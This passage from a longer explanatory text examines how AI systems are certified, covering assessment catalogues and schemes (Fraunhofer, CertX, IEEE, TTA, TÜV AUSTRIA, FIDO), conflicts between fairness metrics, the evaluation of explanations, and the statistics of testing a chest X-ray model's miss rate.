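The company then collects evidence that it has met its criteria. The catalogue suggests measures for the data, the model, the surrounding software and the system's operation, and specifies whether each one calls for documentation, a test report, a process description or a combination. It lists eight measures for unfairness that arises in development, only three of which call for tests. The company can run those tests itself. An assessor may rely on the company's report or carry out independent tests, which Poretschkin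 and colleagues say give a higher level of assurance. Two assessments based on the same catalogue can therefore differ greatly in how much the assessor tested directly.

A system can miss a criterion and still pass. For each relevant dimension, the assessor classes the remaining risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. If any are unacceptable, the assessor must not call the system trustworthy. If all are negligible, the system passes. If some are non-negligible but none are unacceptable, the system can pass only if a conflict between dimensions makes the remaining risks practically unavoidable and the company has justified its priorities.

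Trustworthiness criteria often conflict. For example, publishing more about how a model works makes it more transparent but can help attackers. Suppose the X-ray company wants to compare detection rates between ethnic groups. Hospitals would have to send it each patient's ethnicity, which would make a data leak more harmful. The company therefore collects ethnicity only for a small test sample, and accepts that it may be slow to notice a problem in a small group. The assessor can accept this fairness risk because reducing it further would increase the risk to data protection. If the company had left out ethnicity to save money, the assessor could not pass the system with the same fairness risk.

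This rule is strict as written, but it is hard to check whether a conflict is truly unavoidable. Engineers who stop looking for a solution early will judge more conflicts unavoidable than those who keep looking. The assessor needs to know the field well enough to tell whether another team could have avoided the conflict.

### The scheme presented at SAIA 2024

*AI Assessment in Practice*, presented at the SAIA 2024 symposium on AI assessment, describes a certification scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with CertX, a Swiss certification body. They first analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, including the Fraunhofer catalogue. The scheme sets objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which are the things an applicant has to do or show. The version presented had 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Of the means, 105 concerned reliability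 and six concerned safety.

An applicant can meet many of the objectives with documents. One objective, for example, is to define metrics for the system's performance. To comply, the applicant chooses metrics for each main task, states the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. It can do all of this before anyone tests the system.

Forster and colleagues track the requirements in Jira, a program that software teams use to manage tasks. Each objective is an entry that lists its means of compliance, the relevant phase of the system's life, the risk level, the source documents and whether somebody has approved the evidence. The certifier copies a master project for each client. With 260 items, an assessor could otherwise easily overlook a document that nobody updated.

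Forster and colleagues built an automated test pipeline for the technical requirements. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline retrains the model, reruns the tests and stores the results with the version that produced them. The tests cover explanations, reliability, robustness and security. They identified 95 test methods and more than 55 metrics, and selected 50 methods and 35 metrics to try, partly based on how long they took to run. Either the developer or the certifier can operate the pipeline. If the X-ray company used it and a change between versions 3.2 and 3.3 made the model worse on noisy images, the test results would show this before the release.

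Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and another that detects vehicles on construction sites. They report no scores for either, so their paper shows that the workflow can be applied to two quite different image tasks, but not that the scheme can be used to distinguish good systems from bad ones. This version also did not cover fairness, which they planned to add later, noting that it has no universally accepted metrics. That is a serious gap for software that examines skin, because the same lesion can look different on light and dark skin.

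### An assessment of facial emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did publish scores, in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the AI in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. The original model was no longer under development, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The model classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

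The existing documentation gave the model's accuracy and showed which emotions it confused. The rebuilt model was right on 53.88 per cent of the validation images, about twice the rate of random guessing. Testing also showed, as the documentation had not, that the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to the four emotions. The most probable emotion received only about 27 per cent on average, when four equal probabilities would be 25 per cent each. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, was 1.38, against a maximum of 1.39 for four categories.

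The training images also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model's fairness. Autischer and colleagues added these labels with an automatic tool, which can misjudge faces. They also added images, enlarged the model and changed how they trained it. The new model's accuracy was 68.19 per cent, above their minimum of 60 per cent. Its confidence rose to 78.7 per cent and its entropy fell to 0.53, both of which they counted as improvements in reliability.

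However, more confidence is not always better. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, NPL, 2025) recommends checking a model's calibration, which means comparing its probabilities with how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right in about 70 of every 100 cases to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent. The old model's probabilities were much too low, since it was right twice as often as they implied. If the new model's two figures describe the same images, its probabilities are about ten points too high. A radiologist would probably prefer probabilities that are too low to ones that are too high.

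The fairness results were as follows:

| Group | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Female | 69.78 |
| Male | 66.22 |
| Caucasian | nearly 70 |
| Asian | 67 |
| African-American | 62 |
| Aged 0 to 69 | above 68 |
| Aged 70 and over | 45.61 |

Autischer and colleagues call the accuracy gaps between the sexes and between the racial groups acceptable, without stating a limit in advance. They left the much larger age gap unresolved because they could not find more images of old people, who are not the installation's main audience. They add that this gap would have to be resolved before the system could be certified for other uses. That is reasonable for an art installation, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the gaps were acceptable in all the categories they tested. The model's accuracy for the oldest group is more than 22 points lower, and well below the general minimum of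 60 per cent.

This was self-certification, as the title indicates, and not certification in ISO's sense, because the people who rebuilt the model also chose the minimum, ran the tests and gave the verdict. An independent assessor might have accepted the age gap too, but would more likely have asked for a written restriction on the model's use. For lack of time, Autischer and colleagues examined only fairness and reliability, although other dimensions had a medium protection requirement. Under the catalogue's final rule, nobody can call a system trustworthy on the basis of such an incomplete assessment.

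The exercise is better evidence that the catalogue works as a guide for developers. To address the fairness criteria, the team had to find out who was in its training images, and the reliability criteria led it to look beyond accuracy.

### What two other schemes accept as evidence

IEEE, the international engineers' association, certifies AI products through its CertifAIEd programme. Assessors and developers first consider how the product could affect 26 ethical values, such as dignity and trust. They use the result to decide which of four sets of criteria apply: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias or privacy. The developer then submits evidence, which can include technical documentation, screenshots, minutes of meetings and organisation charts, according to IEEE's guide for developers. The developer compiles this evidence into a "Case for Ethics", which a separate certifier reviews.

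IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) lists what a developer of a high-impact product must supply on bias. Much of the list is organisational, such as contract clauses that specify who is accountable if monitoring fails, but it also includes test results to support the performance threshold and a written justification of the limits on bias. The hospital would find it especially useful that a developer must not move a system to a new setting without tuning it there, and must provide logs of the tuning, along with test results on local data. The X-ray company could not rely only on good results from another hospital with younger patients and newer machines.

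South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) issues a certificate for trustworthy AI called CAT. Its guidebook for developers of AI products and services contains 67 verification items, which NIST (2024), the US standards institute, has matched to its own framework for managing AI risks. The TTA also awards the CAT mark to organisations for their governance of AI. According to Digital Today, the Gyeonggi provincial government received the first such certificate in May 2026, after a review against ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The evidence for a governance certificate concerns matters such as who bears final responsibility (in Gyeonggi, the governor), so a buyer who sees the CAT mark needs to check whether it was awarded to a product or an organisation.

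### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with excellent evidence, certifiers have to decide what counts as fair, and some common definitions cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their base rate, meaning how common the condition is in each group. Suppose that 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women who have a chest X-ray at the hospital have a collapsed lung. The software treats both sexes alike in that, for each, it finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other images.

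| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collapsed lungs | 100 | 50 |
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Other images flagged | 90 of 900 | 95 of 950 |
| All flags | 180 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50 per cent | 32 per cent |

A woman with a collapsed lung is as likely to be flagged as a man with one, but a flag on a woman's image is much less likely to be correct. If radiologists notice this, they may take flags on women's images less seriously, and women could still wait longer.

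This is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *d* and *f* are the same for both sexes but *p* differs, the share of flags that are correct must also differ, unless the software never raises a false alarm or never finds a collapsed lung. The company could make half of the women's flags correct by cutting their false alarms from 95 to 45, but the false-alarm rates would then be unequal, at 4.7 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men.

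Adel and colleagues' 2025 report also describes demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive outcomes across groups. In their example, a school would admit the same share of boys and girls. Applied to the X-rays, this measure would require 180 flags in each group. The software would have to flag 40 more women, although it missed only five women with a collapsed lung. A measure that makes sense for school admissions can therefore be wrong for diagnosis.

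Experts do not agree on a single definition of fairness. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 specialists, mostly from companies that develop language software, about what a fairness certificate should cover. Four favoured a version of demographic parity that first accounts for legitimate differences between people. Five mentioned counterfactual fairness, which roughly means that the result would stay the same if the person belonged to another group. Six spoke of inclusiveness, and nine said that fairness depends on what the system is used for. Thirteen of the interviews were in German, so the sample does not represent experts worldwide, but a wider group would be unlikely to agree more.

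The usual response is to state the chosen definition and threshold openly. Poretschkin and colleagues require the documentation to show how the developer dealt with conflicting definitions. For the X-ray software, equal detection rates matter most, because a missed collapsed lung can kill while a false alarm takes up a minute or two of a radiologist's time. The scheme could certify that detection rates for women and men differ by at most five percentage points, and its report could tell radiologists the share of correct flags for each sex. The conflict would remain, but the hospital could see which definition the scheme put first. IEEE also wants developers to consult the people affected, which seems right because statistical expertise doesn't give anyone special authority to decide who should bear the errors.

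Freiberger and Buchmann warn that an audit of outputs alone can miss unfairness, partly because people belong to several groups at once. For example, suppose four groups have equal numbers of collapsed lungs, and the software finds all of them in young women and old men but only 80 per cent in old women and young men. Comparing results by sex or by age alone would show no difference, because the software finds 90 per cent in women, in men, in the young and in the old. Their six groups of criteria therefore go beyond test results to cover the audit process, governance, data, project planning, modelling and evaluation, and operations.

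### Explanations and their users

Transparency raises a different difficulty, because its quality depends partly on the user. Whether a lung has collapsed does not depend on who reads the result, but Adel and colleagues point out in the NPL report that two clinicians can receive the same explanation and one may find it sound while the other finds it unacceptable. They know of no generally agreed metric for explanations, and write that an assessor ultimately has to gauge how satisfied the intended recipients are.

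Suppose the X-ray software colours the part of the image that contributed most to its score. An experienced radiologist who sees colour along the edge of the lung, where the signs of collapse usually are, can check the spot in seconds. A junior doctor may not know what to look for there, and a patient needs a sentence in plain language. If the assessor asks only radiologists whether the colouring is useful, the certificate gives no assurance that it is useful to junior doctors.

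Adel and colleagues suggest making the judgement more consistent by preferring simple explanations, such as those that highlight few pixels. The assessor can count pixels, but a small patch of colour can still be in the wrong place. User satisfaction is also an unreliable measure, because a convincing explanation of a false alarm may please a doctor while misleading them. It would be more useful to measure what users do. The assessor could give one group of doctors the coloured images and another the plain flags, and compare how often each group recognises a false alarm.

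The criterion should also specify which users it covers. Forster and colleagues set separate transparency objectives for users, people affected by the system and experts, and use both statistical methods and human reviewers to evaluate explanations. A certificate might then state that eight of ten radiologists, but only four of ten junior doctors, could correctly say why the software had flagged an image. The hospital would then know who needs training.

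### What a single mark hides

Most buyers will see only the certification mark, which may not show how well a product scored. Under IEEE's bias criteria, assessors score most of the goals from 1 to 5. The usual passing score is 3, though a goal that involves a particularly strong risk may need more. A product with mostly fives can therefore carry the same mark as one with only threes. The certifier's report gives feedback on each criterion, so a hospital that wants to know more than the result should ask the maker for the report.

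The marks are also hard to compare between schemes, and sometimes within one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that certification should give standardised results so that buyers can rank systems by trustworthiness, and that it should assess systems as people use them, not just the models inside. These aims are in tension, because the more closely the criteria fit one hospital's use, the less useful the result is to another hospital. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, two makers of X-ray software can choose different fairness metrics and targets, and both can pass.

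Separate scores would help reveal a system's weak spots. Poretschkin and colleagues mention a proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group to grade AI on each of several values, like the energy labels on household appliances. A buyer could then see that a product was strong on reliability and weak on transparency. Adel and colleagues recommend a report that starts with the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, states which functions the assessors examined, gives the results and ends with the main flaws. If someone at the hospital has time to read it, such a report would be more useful there than a letter grade.

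Products can be compared only against common thresholds, which make sense only for products that do the same job. IEEE allows for this by letting a sector adapt its general criteria into a "profile". A profile for software that prioritises adults' chest X-rays could fix the metrics, patient groups, kinds of users and minimum scores, so that results from different makers could be compared. Radiologists, makers and patients would first have to agree on its contents, and somebody would have to revise it as the software improved. This is a lot of work for one use of AI, so profiles are likely to appear first where many buyers want the same kind of product.

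## Statistical testing of a machine-learning component

Even if radiologists, makers and patients agreed on minimum scores for chest X-ray software, someone would still have to test whether the model in a given version reaches them. The trained model is a component, meaning a part of the system that a tester can examine alone. The tester gives it X-rays and counts its mistakes. The count is useful only if the tester has chosen the right X-rays, and enough of them.

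### Why a model needs a random test

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argue that a count of this kind should be the core of any conformity assessment of AI. Programmers can sometimes prove that the rules they write for ordinary software are correct. Training a model instead involves adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on its training examples, and small changes to the starting values can produce a very different model. Except in special cases, nobody can calculate in advance how the trained model will behave, and it may handle several similar images correctly but fail on the next.

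Their example is a knife that its maker trained on apples, broccoli and watermelons, but that fails on one variety of apple. Nobody would find this weakness in the maker's records, and probably not in a few demonstrations either. To find out how often the knife fails, somebody has to try it on fruit and vegetables picked at random in the kitchens where people will use it. Medical researchers similarly use randomised studies to establish that a drug works.

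Nessler and colleagues call the quality that such a test can establish "functional trustworthiness". An assessor needs three things to judge it:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough to sample from;
2. minimum performance requirements that reflect the acceptable risks;
3. a statistically valid test of those requirements on independent random samples from the domain.

They also consider human oversight, logs and protection against attackers important, but secondary. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company that offers such assessments and would gain if regulators accepted the argument. However, most of the argument is textbook statistics, which readers can check for themselves.

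### The domain and the minimum requirement

The application domain is the population of inputs and conditions for which the model is meant to work. No formula can describe every X-ray that hospitals will take. Nessler and colleagues therefore ask for a description in words of how somebody could collect one random example at a time, clear enough that independent people who know the field would understand it in the same way. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, divide the description into the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs and the sampling procedure. For the X-ray model, it might read:

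- The model examines front-view chest X-rays of adults whom doctors have not yet treated for a collapsed lung.
- The images come from fixed or portable machines and have at least a stated resolution.
- The tester picks 40 hospitals at random from a national register, and then picks X-rays at random from those that each hospital took in a given three months.

The words "not yet treated" matter because doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model could learn to recognise the drain. It would then score well on a hospital's archive and fail on new patients, who have no drain yet.

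A score also means little unless the reader knows how the test data were sampled. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. A program that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80 per cent if the tester picks parts at random, but 50 per cent if the tester picks equal numbers of each colour.

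The minimum requirements should come from the risk analysis. Engineers usually estimate how likely a failure is and then decide what to do about it. For a trained model, Nessler and colleagues want the analysis to set how likely a failure may be, which gives the developers a target and the tester a requirement to test. For example, one in 50 patients whose collapsed lung the model misses might come to serious harm while waiting, and the company and its medical advisers might accept one such case per 1,000 collapsed lungs. The miss rate *m* must then satisfy *m* × 0.02 ≤ 0.001, so the model may miss at most 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. People will disagree about whether one case in 1,000 is acceptable, and testing cannot settle that disagreement.

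### Fixed test sets and representative training data

Nessler and colleagues reject using an existing public collection of X-rays as the official certification test, although this could save the certifier a lot of work. Fixed benchmarks suit research, where people want to compare methods under identical conditions. Once a certificate depends on a fixed set, makers have a commercial reason to do well on those images, and nobody can rule out that information about them reaches the training process. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because an engineer who has seen which images the last model missed will design the next one with them in mind. The tester should therefore draw the sample after training has ended.

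A laboratory could also keep a test set secret. For a single use, a secret set is as good as a fresh sample from the same population. But it becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each result gives the maker some information about the images, and it becomes outdated as hospitals buy new machines.

Nessler and colleagues are equally critical of rules that require training data to be representative of the application domain. Training examples do not all influence the model equally, so a balanced training set does not guarantee a balanced model. Sometimes an unbalanced set works better. If the X-ray model misses more collapsed lungs in women, the company might add women's X-rays until they outnumber the men's. A strict rule on representativeness would forbid this remedy, even if a test of the finished model showed that it had worked.

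This seems right for any group large enough to test. Some groups are too small, such as patients with a rare chest deformity. Whether the training images included such patients is weak evidence of how well the model will perform on them, but it may be the only evidence available.

### Fifty-nine collapsed lungs without a miss

Let *p* be the model's true miss rate, the share of all collapsed lungs in the application domain that it fails to flag. If the tester draws *n* collapsed lungs independently, the chance that the model flags every one of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the model does flag them all, the tester can ask how high *p* could be before such a result became implausible. By convention, implausible means a chance of 5 per cent or less, so the upper bound on the miss rate is the solution of

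(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Collapsed lungs needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

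Testing the company's limit of 5 per cent therefore requires X-rays of 59 collapsed lungs. The tester has to collect more X-rays than that, because most show no collapse. If 7.5 per cent of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the tester needs about 790 to find 59 cases, and 400,000 to find 30,000. Radiologists also have to establish, independently of the software, which X-rays show a collapsed lung.

The images without a collapse are useful too, because a model that flagged everything would never miss a collapsed lung. The tester has to count false alarms on the same sample, at the same threshold. About 730 of the 790 images would show no collapse, and the model could wrongly flag at most about 8 per cent of them for the test to demonstrate a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent.

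A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a model with a true miss rate of 5 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This protects the hospital well, but a maker's model can fail even when it meets the requirement. A model with a true miss rate of 2 per cent for collapsed lungs is comfortably within the limit, yet it passes the 59-case test only about 30 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30). To pass 95 per cent of the time, a model would have to miss fewer than one collapsed lung in 1,000.

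### Allowing some misses

A larger test that permits a few misses is fairer. If the tester allows up to *k* misses among *n* collapsed lungs, the chance that a model with miss rate *p* passes is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The tester sets *p* to 5 per cent and looks for the smallest *n* at which this sum is no more than 0.05.

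| Misses allowed | Collapsed lungs needed | Chance that a model with a 2 per cent miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30 per cent |
| 1 | 93 | 44 per cent |
| 3 | 153 | 63 per cent |
| 5 | 208 | 76 per cent |
| 10 | 336 | 92 per cent |

The test in every row gives the hospital the same protection against a model that misses 5 per cent. The extra cases mainly help good models to pass, which also helps buyers indirectly. If makers submit 100 models, half with a miss rate of 2 per cent and half with 5 per cent, about 15 of the better models and two or three of the worse ones pass the smallest test. Roughly one certificate in seven then goes to a model that should not have it. In the largest test, about 46 of the better models pass, and the share of undeserved certificates falls to about one in 20.

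The tester must fix the number of cases and the number of misses allowed before looking at any results. A tester who starts with 59 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93 gives the model a second chance to pass, so the risk of passing a model that should fail is no longer limited to 5 per cent.

By the same formula, the maker's own result of 93 out of 100 does not demonstrate a detection rate above 90 per cent, because a model with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would miss seven or fewer out of 100 about 21 per cent of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues work through a similar case. A system that gives 94 correct answers out of 100 fails to demonstrate an accuracy above 90 per cent, because a system with an accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least that well 11.7 per cent of the time. The same proportion in a larger test, 188 out of 200, is enough, because that chance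 falls to 3.2 per cent.

### Subgroups and second attempts

A model can pass a test overall and still perform badly on one type of case. If 20 per cent of collapsed lungs appear on portable X-rays, a random sample of 336 collapsed lungs will include about 67 on portable X-rays. A model that misses seven of those 67 and three of the other 269 has ten misses and passes, although it misses more than 10 per cent of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays.

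The remedy is to draw a separate sample from each group that matters. The tester can still estimate the overall miss rate by weighting each group's miss rate by its share of real cases. If 80 per cent of cases come from fixed machines, with a miss rate of 2 per cent, and 20 per cent come from portable ones, with a miss rate of 8 per cent, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 per cent.

If the scheme requires a pass in each of four groups (women and men, each on fixed and portable machines), a model that is bad for even one group has at most a 5 per cent chance of a certificate, because it must pass that group's test. The requirement also makes good models more likely to fail. A model that misses 2 per cent of collapsed lungs in every group has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing four tests of 59 cases each. With 336 cases per test, its chance rises to about 72 per cent, but the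 tester needs 1,344 cases of collapsed lung in total.

The calculation changes if the maker may advertise whichever groups it passed. If the miss rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of an undeserved pass by the number of claims. With four claims, the allowed chance is 1.25 per cent per test, and each test requires 86 flawless cases instead of 59.

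Repeated attempts have the same effect, since a company that fails can change its model slightly and apply again. Schweighofer and colleagues propose the "fallback procedure", which spreads the 5 per cent over a planned series of versions, perhaps 1 per cent to each of five. Version 3.2 would then need 90 flawless cases. If it passed, its 1 per cent would carry over, and the tester could examine version 3.3 at 2 per cent, with 77 cases. If it failed, its share would be lost, and version 3.3 would also need 90. Each version needs a fresh sample, so this would be expensive for a maker that releases a new model every month.

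### TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue and the faults it brought to light

TÜV AUSTRIA and the Johannes Kepler University Linz began work on an audit catalogue for machine learning in 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first edition. This edition applied only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and it graded applications by four levels of criticality. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the 2021 paper only summarizes the framework, so an outsider cannot repeat an audit from it.

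Schweighofer and colleagues describe the second edition, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core, and their 13 sections run from the purpose of the model through data, development and testing to operation and documentation. The central requirement is the three-part test that Nessler and colleagues call for, but the auditors also examine how the developers built the model, because a mistake in development can invalidate a good test score. As of September 2025, the scheme was not accredited.

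They also list typical mistakes from several years of audits, though not how often each one occurred. The most instructive is data leakage, in which information the model should not have reaches it during development and inflates its score. Some companies had put images from the same video into both the training and test data. Others had cleaned and rescaled all their data before splitting off the test set, so the training data already reflected the test cases.

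In a well-known example of leakage, researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so many patients had images in both the training and test sets, and the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. The model performed worse when the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set. An auditor who read only the first test report would have seen a large test set and a good score.

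Other companies had defined the application domain too vaguely. One kind of system had training and test data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although the maker intended to sell it across Europe. Some developers had simulated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so nobody knew how the model behaved under the real conditions.

Neglected bias often came from data in which some groups were missing or rare. The catalogue requires developers to work through a list of common biases and to set limits for their fairness measures in advance, as they do with minimum performance requirements.

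Finally, some companies had no means of noticing drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to the correct answers after the system goes into use. Checking inputs is cheaper than checking answers, because it doesn't require a radiologist to label new images. Schweighofer and colleagues justify it with a bound. If *p* is the domain that the tester sampled and *q* is the domain after the change, then

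|error(*p*) − error(*q*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*),

as long as the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Here *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of images. If the share of portable X-rays rises from 20 to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, *d* is 0.3, and the error rate can rise by at most 30 percentage points. It will usually rise far less. A large shift is therefore a reason to test the model again on labelled images, but does not show that the model has become worse.

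### From the model to the whole software

A model can pass its test and still be part of software that fails. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), arranges the testing of an AI system in levels. It takes the four levels common to all software and adds data quality testing and model testing between the first and second.

| Test level | What a tester might check in the X-ray software |
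|---|---|
| Unit | The code that opens an image file works |
| Data quality | The labels on the training images are correct |
| Model | The model finds enough collapsed lungs |
| Integration | A high score reaches the program that sorts the list |
| System | The complete software moves the right image to the top |
| Acceptance | The radiologists can work with the result |

A component certificate covers only the model. If a programmer had reversed the sorting order, the model would still find 95 per cent of collapsed lungs, but the software would put those cases at the bottom of the list. Integration testing should catch this error.

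Under the ISO/IEC specification, developers choose tests based on a risk assessment and do not have to run every test at every level. They also need to repeat the original model tests periodically once the system is in use. The specification sets no pass mark, so it helps a laboratory organise its tests but cannot replace minimum requirements for a particular product.

### The FIDO Alliance's biometric tests

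The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for passwordless login, applies many of these ideas in its certification scheme for biometric components, such as the part of a phone that recognises its owner's face or fingerprint. Laboratories test the components and report to the Alliance, which issues the certificates. The Alliance also accredits the laboratories itself instead of relying on a national accreditation body. The testing company iBeta became the first accredited laboratory in 2018 and completed the first component certification soon after.

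A biometric component can let the wrong person in (a false accept) or reject the owner (a false reject). FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits for both errors at four levels of certification, along with a limit on how often the component accepts a spoof, such as a fake finger.

| Level | People in the accuracy test | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
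| 1 | 25 | 1 per cent | 7 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 2 | 25 | 1 per cent | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01 per cent | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |

The maker chooses the component's threshold but cannot change it during the test, so the maker cannot use a strict setting to avoid false accepts and then a lenient one to avoid false rejects.

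The laboratory can demonstrate a false-accept rate of one in 10,000 with only 245 people by comparing everyone with everyone else, which gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If the component produces no false matches, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the false-accept rate of 3/29,890, or almost exactly 0.01 per cent.

However, the pairs are not independent, because one person with an unusually common type of face could cause dozens of errors. When errors occur, the laboratory therefore uses bootstrapping. A computer draws 245 people at random from the 245 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then redraws their comparisons in the same way and calculates the false-accept rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times. If the results vary widely depending on who is included, the upper bound rises.

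The Alliance uses a confidence level of 80 per cent rather than the more usual 95 per cent, so a component whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five. In the Alliance's own simulation of 298,900 comparisons, a component could make 23 errors and still pass, compared with 17 at 95 per cent. The Alliance expects makers to aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance. That is plausible, but it relies on the makers' caution for some of the protection that a stricter test would give.

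At levels 1 and 2, the laboratory demonstrates only that false accepts are below 1 per cent. The maker must supply its own data to support a rate of one in 10,000, and the laboratory checks that the maker's report follows the rules and is consistent with the independent results. A plus sign after the level means that the laboratory has produced its own evidence for the lower rate.

For the spoof test, the laboratory chooses six simple and eight more difficult ways of making a fake. It uses every method on the same 15 people, which gives 210 fakes. Materials for fake fingers include Play-Doh, gelatine and wood glue. Four of the more difficult methods must target the component's specific technology. The tester presents each fake ten times, which makes 150 attempts per method. At levels 2 and 2+, no more than ten of the 150 may succeed. This limit applies to the observed rate, with no allowance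 for chance. Even if all the attempts were independent, ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 9 per cent at the Alliance's usual 80 per cent confidence.

Testing these attacks fills a gap in random testing. Nessler and colleagues concede that an attacker's inputs usually lie outside the application domain, so a random sample contains almost none of them. A false-accept rate of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't measure how often a thief with a mould of the owner's finger would succeed. The spoof test covers such thieves if they use one of the 14 methods or something similar.

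The scheme also guards against leakage of test data. Laboratories recruit people for the test instead of using a stored collection of faces. When a laboratory tests software in its own computing environment, the maker may not keep the test images. The tests also cover a range of configurations, such as phones with different thicknesses of glass over the sensor.

The selection of test participants is less satisfactory. The Alliance sets quotas, such as 25 to 40 per cent for each of three adult age groups, but does not require a random sample. Participants must have experience with the device and be motivated to succeed, so results may be worse in everyday use, for example when a tired person tries to unlock a phone in the rain.

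An optional test compares false reject rates across groups defined by age, gender and skin tone, and each group's rate must stay below 6 per cent. Because some groups have little more than 50 people, the Alliance chose a limit that would rarely make a group look different by chance. The test is therefore better at avoiding false findings of unfairness than at detecting moderate real differences, and it does not cover false accepts.

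### Rare harms

The worst failures are often the rarest, which makes them hard to test for statistically. To demonstrate a miss rate below one in 10,000, a model that detects collapsed lungs would have to flag every one of 30,000 confirmed cases, and few laboratories could collect that many. Nessler and colleagues write that a large effort is "inevitable" for many applications. They allow some shortcuts if a precise mathematical argument supports them in the particular case.

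One shortcut is to include a larger share of difficult cases in the test than occurs in practice, then reduce their weight in the result. Small collapses, which are easier to overlook, might make up 10 per cent of the total. If a tester draws 200 small collapses and 100 larger ones, and the model misses ten of the small ones and none of the others, the estimated overall miss rate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 per cent. But from 100 larger collapses without a miss, the tester can conclude only that the miss rate for these is below about 3 per cent, which could add 2.7 percentage points to the total. The shortcut therefore works only if the tester has independent reason to believe that the model almost never misses a large collapse.

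Artificial images are another option. They are cheap and can show that a model fails, but they are less convincing evidence that it works, since darkening an ordinary X-ray may not reproduce what a portable machine does to an image. The filters that Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits illustrate this problem.

A tester can multiply the miss rates of a model and a radiologist to get their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. If the model misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs and the radiologist misses 2 per cent, multiplying gives one miss in 1,000. The errors probably aren't independent, because a faint collapse is hard for both to see. The tester would have to measure how often both miss the same case, which again requires a large sample.

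The FIDO Alliance's method of comparing everyone with everyone else produces tens of thousands of trials from a few hundred people, but it works only for tasks that compare pairs. For the X-ray model, it is more honest to certify the miss rate that the test can support. A hospital that knows this rate is below 5 per cent can plan for the remaining misses by having a radiologist read every unflagged image within a few hours. If even one miss in 10,000 were intolerable and no such safeguard existed, a sample of a few hundred cases would not justify using the model, and a certifier should not imply that it did.

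### Samples from the real world

The objection that nobody can draw a truly random sample from the real world is harder to answer. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists specifiability and the representativeness of data among the main challenges in certifying machine learning. Some products, such as general-purpose chatbots, may have no domain that can be defined precisely enough to sample from, and even a narrow medical product raises difficulties.

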